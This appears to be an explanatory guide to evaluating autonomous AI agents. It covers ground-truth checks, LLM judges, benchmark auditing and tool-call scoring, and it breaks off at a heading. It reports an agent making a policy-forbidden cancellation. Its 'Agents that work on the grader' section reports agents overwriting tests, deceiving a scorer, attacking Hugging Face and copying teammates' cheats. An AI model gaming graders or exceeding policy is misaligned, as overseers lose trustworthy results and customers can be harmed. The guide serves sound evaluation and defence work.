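# How to evaluate autonomous AI agents: outcomes, tool calls, reasoning and memory, graded by ground truth, LLM judges and human review

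## What an agent run leaves behind to be scored

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act. The model by itself takes in and produces text. The software, which developers call a scaffold or harness, gives the model a list of tools, such as a database lookup or a command that edits a file. When the model writes a tool call, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the job ends or the agent reaches a step limit. Companies use agents to handle support requests and to write and debug software.

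Testing an agent differs from testing the model inside it. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to inspecting an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under varied driving conditions. An agent's score therefore belongs to the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also says. A team that changes the scaffold has to test again.

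An agent run also leaves more to score than a chatbot's answer. It produces a record of what the agent did and, separately, changes to the world, such as a deleted booking or an edited file. The record may not match the actual changes, which causes much of the difficulty of evaluating agents.

A *task* is one test case, with defined inputs and criteria for success. A *run*, which some writers call a trial or episode, is one attempt at a task. Testers usually do several runs of each task because a model's output varies between attempts. The *transcript*, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of a run: the messages, the tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model wrote down. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether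 the reservation exists in the database. A *grader* is the program, model or person that scores all or part of a run.

### One run, from request to changed database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) includes the complete transcript of a successful run. τ-bench is a benchmark, a public set of test tasks, for customer-service agents. It includes an invented airline with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and it can reach the database only through the tools. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

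In this run, a customer called Mia Li asks for a flight from New York to Seattle. The agent asks for her user ID and some trip details, then calls a tool that fetches her profile. The tool returns structured data showing gold membership, two credit cards, and two travel certificates worth $100 and $250. The agent then searches for direct flights on 20 May and finds two, which leave at one and six in the morning, but she doesn't want to leave before eleven. A search for one-stop routes returns four, two of which leave late enough, and she picks the cheaper one at $255. She asks to pay with both certificates. The agent replies that the policy allows only one per reservation, proposes to charge $250 to the larger certificate and $5 to a card, and asks her to confirm.

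The agent calls the booking tool only after she agrees. That call is the run's single *write*, a call that changes data in the environment. The three earlier calls were reads. The booking tool returns the new reservation record, the agent tells her the flight is booked, and the conversation ends. The database now holds one more reservation than before.

How much of an agent's reasoning appears in the transcript depends on the set-up. Yao and colleagues also tested agents in a format called ReAct, in which the model writes out a thought before every action. The agent that served Mia Li used the model's built-in tool calling and wrote no such thoughts, but a reader can still infer some of its reasoning. For instance, it told her that three checked bags were free, which it could only have worked out by combining the membership level in her profile with the baggage rules in the policy.

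Each task in the benchmark has a stored answer that the agent cannot see. For this task, the answer is the single booking that should result, including the flights, the payment split and the number of bags. A reference answer fixed independently of the grader is called the *ground truth*. A *final-state check* is a program that compares the outcome with the ground truth, and Mia Li's run passes it.

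### A cancellation that the policy forbids

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor benchmark that reuses the same airline, with 50 tasks, six tools that write and six that read. One task is a small trap for the agent, printed in full in *τ²-bench*, a page of documentation for the testing toolkit EvalScope. A customer named Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, but only if he gets a refund. His script has him say that a phone representative told him a service agent could help. If the agent refuses, he is to add that the representative approved the cancellation.

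The airline's policy, as Yao and colleagues print it, lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may always cancel, while economy and basic economy passengers need travel insurance that covers their reason. Sanchez booked more than 24 hours ago and meets none of the other conditions, and a claim about what somebody said on the phone is not grounds for cancelling. A correct agent looks up the customer and the reservation, then declines the request. The reference for the task therefore contains two reads, no write, and the sentence "Agent should not approve the cancellation."

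The cancellation tool does not enforce these rules, and the policy includes a warning to the agent about this. A call with a valid reservation number will go through whether or not the customer is entitled to cancel.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) records a run of this task in which gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the agent. The conversation never established that any of the conditions for cancelling had been met. The agent called the cancellation tool anyway, the database recorded the cancellation, and the exchange ended smoothly and politely.

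Two graders then scored the run. The final-state check compared the database with the reference and failed the run because a reservation that should have been active was cancelled. An *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade runs, read the transcript and passed the run.

Under the airline's rules, the check is right and the judge is wrong. Missing information explains the judge's error at best partly. The judge had the conversation and the log of tool calls but neither the reference nor the policy, yet Im found that the same judge model also passed forbidden writes of this kind when the policy was in its prompt. The record it was given showed a customer asking for something, an agent doing it, and a courteous goodbye, as the records of most successful service calls do.

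### What to score, and who scores it

The outcome is the first of four things that an evaluator can score. In this case, it is whether the reservation is still active. The system's owner usually cares most about the outcome, but an evaluator can learn little from it about how the agent got there. An agent that never looked up the reservation would leave the same database behind as one that looked it up, read the booking date and then gave in to the customer. A good outcome can also hide faults. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent may make the right change without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks their policy but still passes their check.

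An evaluator can score tool calls separately. In the Sanchez task, the evaluator would check whether the agent fetched the right customer and reservation, using the correct identifiers, and whether it made any calls it should not have.

Progress and reasoning concern the steps between tool calls. The agent had to compare the booking time with the current time, see that more than 24 hours had passed, check the remaining exceptions, and conclude that none applied. Scoring each step can show where the run went wrong.

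A run can also be scored on memory, which is whether the agent retains earlier information and uses it when it matters. If Sanchez says near the start that he will not cancel without a refund, the agent must still respect that condition ten messages later. Mohammadi and colleagues describe tests of this in conversations of more than 600 turns. Their survey also covers speed and cost, which measure what a run consumed and which anyone can read from the logs.

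A program can score only what somebody has written a check for, such as a database field, a test result, or the name and arguments of a tool call. A check takes very little time or compute to run, but it can be slow to write. Yao and colleagues revised the customers' scripts over repeated trial runs to make sure that each task had exactly one correct result. In the retail half of the benchmark, they ran every task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates. They describe this as accepting slow annotation in exchange for fast evaluation.

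An LLM judge works from the text the evaluator puts in its prompt, and it can apply criteria that nobody knows how to program, such as whether an explanation was clear. Each verdict costs little. Im paid $5.10 to have a small model judge 2,160 runs with the policy attached, or about a quarter of a cent per run, and roughly three cents per run for a much stronger model. Producing a run can cost more than judging it. Barres and colleagues report about 8.6 cents per task for the agent and 5.9 cents for the simulated customer. The larger expense is checking whether the judge's verdicts can be trusted, because that requires people.

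A human reviewer can see everything the other graders see, if the evaluator supplies it, and can also notice faults that nobody thought to ask about. But human review takes time. Im gave two human annotators a sample of 120 runs to read against a policy document, and the median transcript was nearly 12,000 characters long. At that length, the study's full set of 2,160 runs would total about 25 million characters.

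### How graders go wrong, and how to measure it

A grader can accept a bad run (a *false pass*), as the judge did with the Sanchez cancellation, or reject a good one (a *false fail*). Final-state checks produce false fails when the ground truth is mistaken or too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the reference allowed for. Errors in the reference are not rare. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks as having known problems, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies.

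*Recall* is the share of real faults that a grader finds. (In tests of memory, it means the share of required items that a system retrieves.) If 20 runs out of 100 are bad, and a grader accepts 5 of the bad ones and rejects 8 of the good ones, it has caught 15 of the 20 faults, and its recall is 75 per cent. A grader that rejects every run has a recall of 100 per cent, so recall should be reported with the number of false fails, which is 8 in this example.

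Published error rates also use different denominators. The 5 false passes in this example are 5 per cent of all runs but 25 per cent of the bad ones. Im reports false passes and false fails as shares of all runs. Others divide by the bad runs or the good runs alone, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

All these measures assume that somebody knows which runs were really bad. Often the best available evidence is that two graders agree, and simple percentage agreement can mislead. If 90 runs out of 100 are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with a careful reviewer 90 per cent of the time while detecting nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

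kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. The reviewer passes 90 per cent of runs and the judge passes all of them, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the graders agree less often than they would by chance.

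Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the graders' skill. If two reviewers agree on 84 runs out of 100 and each passes half the runs, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.68. If each passes 80 per cent instead, chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.5, although they still agree on 84 runs. The same thing happened with Im's two annotators, who labelled a sample of retail and airline runs, met to settle what counted as complying with the written policy, and then labelled the runs again. Their raw agreement on compliance rose from 0.650 to 0.742, but kappa slipped from 0.317 to 0.306 because both had begun to answer "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

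## Checking the final outcome against ground truth

If the correct end state is known before a run begins, an evaluator can compare the agent's final state with it instead of relying on graders to agree. This check always gives the same verdict for the same end state, but the verdict can still be wrong, because people wrote the task, the reference and the comparison. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that have to hold. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes if, and only if, the agent completed the task. The paper found flaws in task validity in seven of the ten widely used benchmarks it assessed, and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

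### Writing a task that a program can check

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, such as bug reports and support tickets. A set this small is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Each task should be clear enough that two domain experts, working separately, would pass and fail the same runs. If the instruction is only "help the customer with her refund", one expert might pass an agent that explained the refund policy, while another would fail it for not returning the money. With "Refund order 1182 in full to the original card", the experts would agree, and a programmer would have a definite result to check.

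The agent must also be able to find out everything the check requires. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which found that a task could omit where to save a script even though the tests checked only one location. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a subtler mismatch in its own tasks. The instructions told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

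The task writer should then create a reference solution that ought to pass and run the check on it. If it fails, the task or the check is faulty. If it passes, the task has at least one solution, but the check might still reject other correct ones. Trial runs with real agents provide more evidence. When a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts at a task, Anthropic suspects the task before the model. Zhu and colleagues also look for agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks, which suggests they are using a shortcut.

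Some tasks should require the agent to refuse or to leave things alone, as in the Sanchez cancellation. Anthropic learned this while testing Claude's decisions about when to search the web. A test set containing only questions that need a search rewards a model that searches for everything, so the team added questions the model could answer from what it already knew, such as who founded Apple. However, an agent that does nothing may pass tasks that call for refusal or inaction.

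Each run should start from an identical, clean copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Zhu and colleagues cite a worse case in KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors. The correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, where the agent's program could read them. Shared resources can also lower scores. If ten runs fail because one machine ran out of memory, the failures reflect a single fault in the machine, not the agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing software versions, freezing the environment at release, and halting the evaluation when an outside service breaks.

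In customer-service tests, the simulated customer is part of the environment too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on τ-bench's retail tasks in which the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A team comparing two agents should use the same model as the customer for both.

Where a task has separable parts, Anthropic recommends partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, and a single pass or fail loses the difference. The parts have to be worth something separately, however. A booking on the right flight that charges the wrong person's card is not half a success. The share of complete passes should appear beside the partial score, because an agent can collect a respectable number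 of points without ever finishing a job. (Credit for steps along the way, as opposed to parts of the end state, belongs to the scoring of progress.)

### Four ways to compare an outcome with a reference

τ²-bench compares databases. To build a reference of this kind, an evaluator takes a fresh copy of the database, carries out the correct writes and keeps the result. After the agent's run, a program compares the agent's database with that result. For a booking like Mia Li's, the new reservation has to match and every other record has to stay as it was. For Raj Sanchez's request, the reference is simply the starting database. Barres and colleagues also added a telecoms setting to τ²-bench in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as switching a phone's mobile data on. The agent can then reach the right end state only by giving instructions that the customer can follow.

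Zhu and colleagues set three requirements for comparing states. The reference must include every end state that a successful agent could reach. The comparison must cover what should stay the same as well as what should change, or it will miss an agent that books the right flight but also deletes someone else's booking. The correct state must be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by chance.

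For software, the usual check is a test suite. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, works. Each problem is a fault that was reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and fixed by a developer. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the agent's version, and the agent must pass them all without seeing them. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the developer's fix, so a failure there shows that the agent has broken something else.

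OSWorld gives the agent a virtual computer with ordinary desktop software, which it operates by mouse and keyboard. No single database records the result, so each task has its own script that checks a saved file, a configuration setting, the contents of an application's database or a property of something on the screen, whichever would show that the work is done. If the task were to change a browser's default search engine, the script would check the browser's settings, not the agent's closing message. Anthropic notes that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, similarly checks purchases by looking for the order in the shop's own records instead of relying on the confirmation page.

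Answer matching suits tasks whose product is a fact, such as a company's third-quarter revenue. A program compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. An exact comparison rejects correct answers that are worded differently or include extra words. Searching for the stored answer within the reply allows extra words, but it also accepts replies that negate the right answer or list every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues advise stating the required format in the task itself. The mathematics benchmark MATH, for example, is graded on the assumption that the agent's answer begins with "Answer:", which an agent has no reason to guess.

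### Good runs that a check rejects

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the computed results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 per cent. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the grader had rejected the answer 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95 per cent. Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from the new scaffold, so the 53 points do not measure grading error alone.

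The τ²-bench booking that the same model "failed" by using a loophole is harder to classify. Adding the model's result to the reference would turn the fail into a pass. But an airline might object that the loophole is a mistake in its policy that a good agent should not exploit, in which case the policy needs rewriting and the reference can stay. The check alone is not enough to decide which to change, and someone had to read the transcript to notice the issue.

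*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common wrong fails are by auditing 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models from different companies examined every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The audit found that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3 per cent, were wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task but the check rejected the result. In the other 7, the task was broken and no agent could have passed.

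| Benchmark | What the check inspects | Failed runs audited | Task done but rejected | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
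| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The faults differ with the type of check. WebArena failed an agent that had correctly picked out the posts recommending a single book. An agent working on an AssistantBench question about places to eat hit a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. WorkArena, which checks specific database fields, produced no detected errors, but with only 24 runs, a true error rate of one in ten could have gone unseen.

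An error rate like this can change a headline score. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 10.7 per cent of the runs marked as failures were actually successes, the share that Dong and colleagues found. About 6 of the 60 failed runs should then have passed, and the agent's real score is about 46. This assumes that all 40 passes were genuine, which the audit cannot confirm because it covered only failures. The 150 runs also came in roughly equal numbers from benchmarks of very different sizes, except for OSWorld, so the average describes only this sample, not computer-use tests in general.

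A check that is correct at release can also become outdated. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked, because websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions while the scripts still looked for the old page elements. The Chrome section understated the performance of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points.

### Bad runs that a check accepts

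The best-known false passes come from the original τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Those tasks request things that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that tried to serve the customers had scored 35 per cent. In the retail tasks, only 6 per cent could be passed by doing nothing.

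*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says τ-bench's database check shows both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the correct actions. The check shows neither for the forbidden requests, and this affects how published scores should be read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 30 per cent for GPT-5 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 on 50 public τ-bench airline tasks. If the same share of those tasks were forbidden requests, an agent that did nothing would have beaten both models.

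Zhu and colleagues measured the original τ-bench, so a team using τ²-bench should run the do-nothing agent itself rather than rely on the 38 per cent figure. The run takes almost no compute. The team should report the do-nothing score beside the real scores, and separate the results for tasks that need a change from those for tasks that need none. A second dummy agent, which replies with everything it can find, tests whether an agent can pass by returning too much information. In τ-bench, 2 per cent of airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of retail tasks were graded by searching the agent's reply for a piece of database text, so an agent that printed the whole database would have passed them.

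Other false passes occur because a check looks for a sign of success instead of success itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, it checked the database's log for a certain command, which could appear there even if the database had not executed it. Correcting this and a second fault reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. KernelBench tests an agent's code on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

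Test suites share this limit because they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an expert-checked version of SWE-bench, without a correct fix. These false passes made 24 per cent of the top 50 places on its leaderboard wrong. Even when a fix works, a project's maintainers may refuse it, and an agent may break a rule while still leaving the database in the correct final state. Outcome checks cannot detect either problem, so human reviewers have to judge whether a fix is acceptable, and a check on tool calls has to catch the broken rule.

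### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original benchmark. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

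OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the problems. The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the 138, was that the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the description did not specify. One such problem comes from a code change that fixed three faults, but the description mentions only one of them.

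The 59.4 per cent applies to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or one in six, would be faulty, although experts had already screened the set.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the description omits, a model can't pass by working from the description alone, but it can if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of the software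 had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

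If 30 per cent of tasks are broken and a model passes 80 per cent, at least a tenth of all tasks are both broken and passed. Some of those passes may come from tests that cover too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. Broken tasks can therefore make a score too low or too high, and these errors may not cancel out.

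In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is probably the most useful to someone choosing a model, because it shows directly whether the ranking depends on faulty tasks.

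### Using language models to audit the benchmark

Expert review is slow, and the experts who wrote a benchmark are badly placed to notice what they left out. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built a tool called BenchGuard that gives a language model the four parts of a task together and has it look for contradictions between them. They sort faults into four categories with 14 subcategories:

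- *Ground truth* (three subcategories): the reference solution uses the wrong logic, mishandles data or produces the wrong format.
- *Evaluation* (five): the grading script contradicts the instructions, covers too little, sets the wrong tolerance, ignores random variation or relies on a biased judge.
- *Instruction* (three): the task description omits a requirement, contradicts itself or asks for something impossible.
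- *Environment* (three): software is missing, a file path is wrong, or the machine has too few resources.

A reviewer who looks at one part at a time can't see many of these faults. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, one instruction required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched the list for ordinary drug names. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

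Tu and colleagues measured recall on 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Independent experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 exactly, a recall of 54 per cent. Five models together identified 20, or 83 per cent, for less than $15. But reviewing their output takes considerable human attention, because the five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. Some of the extra findings were valuable. For example, all five models flagged that one reference solution silently discarded two samples, a problem the experts had not flagged.

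In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks on a much larger scale. Their auditor is an agent that inspects a benchmark's files with command-line tools. It flagged at least one major issue in 25.7 per cent of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks. The share was 14.1 per cent for coding benchmarks, 20.6 per cent for agent and tool-use benchmarks, and 42.2 per cent for safety benchmarks, many of which depend on complicated grading.

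The auditor's flags still need to be confirmed. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings by hand and found that 73 per cent were correct and another 18 per cent were partly correct. To measure recall, they compared the auditor's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. The auditor had found 14 of the 21 issues exactly, or 17 including partial matches. It had also flagged both of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI cited as examples.

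These recall figures count only faults that somebody else had already found, not those that the experts and the models both missed, so true recall may be lower. An automated audit works best as a filter before human review, which is how OpenAI used it, and a clean report does not prove that a benchmark is sound. Giving the auditor transcripts of real runs helps. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited with and without transcripts, the auditor flagged more tasks with major issues when it could also read the agents' actions and the test results.

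### Agents that work on the grader

A faulty check matters more when an agent looks for the fault. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could write to the test files. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs.

Agents have since attempted far more than this on their own initiative. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to deceive the automated scorer during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.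 Broken tasks can therefore lead agents to look for ways to cheat as well as lower their scores, which is another reason to find these tasks before giving them to capable agents.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 7 per cent of programming agents cheated on a faulty test when working alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected helped somewhat, but many agents still copied it. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

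An evaluator should therefore put answers, tests and grading code where the agent cannot read or change them. Hiding them, or telling the agent not to look, is not enough. The safest arrangement is to copy the agent's finished work into a fresh environment and grade it there with an untouched copy of the tests. Runs should not share storage, version histories or records of earlier submissions unless the evaluation is testing teamwork. The evaluator should block internet access if the task does not need it, because solutions to public benchmarks are often online. Agents also need a way to report that a task looks impossible without being penalised for it. If a cheat gets through, deleting it from any record that other agents can read is safer than labelling it as rejected.

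## Scoring tool calls

A final-state check can pass an agent that broke the rules, but the transcript lists every tool call the agent made, with its arguments and result. An evaluator can use this list to check whether the agent needed a tool, whether it chose the right one, whether the arguments were correct, whether the call ran, whether the calls came in an acceptable order, and whether the agent did anything forbidden. Scoring each check separately helps because different faults need different fixes. For example, refunding the wrong amount is a different fault from using the refund tool when it should not have been used.

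### Whether the agent needed a tool

As in Anthropic's web-search tests, some requests should need no tool and others should require one. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark of function calling (another name for tool calling), labels them negative and positive queries. On some negative queries, one particular tool is the wrong choice. On others, any call is an error. The agent passes a positive query only if it calls every required tool with the correct arguments. The benchmark then reports two figures:

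recall = positive queries passed / all positive queries

accuracy = all queries passed / all queries

Recall measures only the positive queries. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 80 positive queries but calls a tool on all 20 negative ones. Its recall is 75 per cent and its accuracy is 60 per cent. If it had called no tools on the negative queries, its accuracy would be 80 per cent and its recall would not change.

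Negative queries, for which the correct response is to call no tool, are most revealing when the available tool looks relevant. One such query in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the most widely used benchmark of tool calling, is about traffic laws in Texas. A model tested in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) responded by calling a tool named `lawsuit_search`. Three fine-tuned models made 17, 11 and 6 needless calls on 240 negative queries, and in every case the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the question's wording.

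### Choosing tools and filling in arguments

Suppose a shop expects its support agent to handle a $40 refund with four calls: `find_order`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund(40)` and `notify`. The agent instead calls `find_order` twice, then `issue_refund(45)`, then `notify`. An evaluator can pair each call in the reference with at most one of the agent's calls and compute:

precision = paired calls / calls the agent made

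recall = paired calls / calls in the reference

If only the tool names have to match, three calls pair up. The agent's second `find_order` and the reference's `check_eligibility` have no match, so precision and recall are both 3/4. If the arguments have to match too, the refund of 45 no longer pairs with the refund of 40, and both figures fall to 2/4. The difference between the two results is due to the argument error alone. Removing duplicate calls before scoring would raise name precision to 3/3, but the score would no longer reflect the repeated lookup.

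These fractions give every mistake the same weight. The second lookup probably did no harm, the extra $5 cost the shop money, and the missing eligibility check broke its policy.

Arguments are harder to compare than tool names because different arguments can produce the same action. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) reviewed the errors of a small phone model and found that many were only differences in form. In one, the reference call for sending an email included an optional setting, `create_chooser: false`, which the model left out. Strict matching failed the call even though the phone would have done the same thing. In others, the model reworded a text message. An evaluator can avoid most of these false failures by filling in default values before comparing, converting dates and numbers to one format, and keeping free text out of the exact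 match.

BFCL handles part of this problem by parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from each argument and its value. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* because it scales to thousands of functions. It doesn't require a working copy of every function, as running them all would.

### Whether the call ran

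An execution-based check runs the call, then looks for an error or compares the result with the expected one. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) sorts failed calls by the first of four requirements they miss: the function must exist, the arguments must fit its definition, the agent must already have obtained each value it passes, and each value must be correct. Models most often failed by using a value they had not yet obtained, such as an order number that no earlier call had returned.

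A call that runs without an error may still be wrong. A payment system will accept `issue_refund(45)` even if the correct refund is 40. An agent that gets an error, reads it and corrects its call has shown a useful skill, but the failed call lowers its precision score. For this reason, the Tool-Veritas benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), records success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair.

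### Matching the order of calls

Evaluators commonly compare an agent's whole sequence of tool calls with a reference sequence in one of three ways. *Exact-sequence* matching requires the same calls in the same order, with no extra calls. *In-order* matching requires every reference call in the reference order but allows other calls in between. *Any-order* matching requires only that every reference call appears, in any order.

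An evaluator can check a run against rules instead of comparing the whole sequence of calls. A required-call rule names a call the agent must make and, if necessary, another call it must precede. A forbidden-call rule names a call or a transition between calls that must not occur. The refund desk needs one ordering rule, which requires `check_eligibility` to come before `issue_refund`. The table applies each method to five runs. It assumes that the eligibility tool accepts the order number the customer gave, so the agent can check eligibility before or after looking up the order.

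| What the agent did | Precision, recall (with arguments) | Exact sequence | In order | Any order | Eligibility rule | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order twice, skipped the eligibility check, refunded 45 | 2/4, 2/4 | fail | fail | fail | broken | fail |
| Skipped the eligibility check, refunded 40 | 3/3, 3/4 | fail | fail | fail | broken | pass |
| Refunded 40, then checked eligibility | 4/4, 4/4 | fail | fail | pass | broken | pass |
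| Checked eligibility before looking up the order, refunded 40 | 4/4, 4/4 | fail | fail | pass | kept | pass |
| Looked up the order twice, checked eligibility, refunded 40 | 4/5, 4/4 | fail | pass | pass | kept | pass |

The agent that refunded 40 without checking eligibility still passes the final-state check, because this customer happened to be eligible. The agent that checked eligibility after paying has perfect precision and recall. Exact-sequence matching rejects all five runs, including the two that a manager would accept, and in-order matching rejects one of those two. The eligibility rule accepts the two acceptable runs and rejects the other three.

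Combining precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, does not help. The agent that skipped the eligibility check and refunded 40 gets 0.86, while an agent that did everything right but looked up the order three times would get 0.80.

In-order and any-order matching both ignore extra calls, so an evaluator who uses them needs forbidden-call rules to catch, for example, a second refund. Whether an extra read-only call matters depends on the business. In *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes a testing tool for agents written in Java, a catalogue request may use only a direct lookup by product. An agent that searches the catalogue first can return a correct description and still break that rule. The workflow's owner decides which calls are allowed and writes this into the test case.

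### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures

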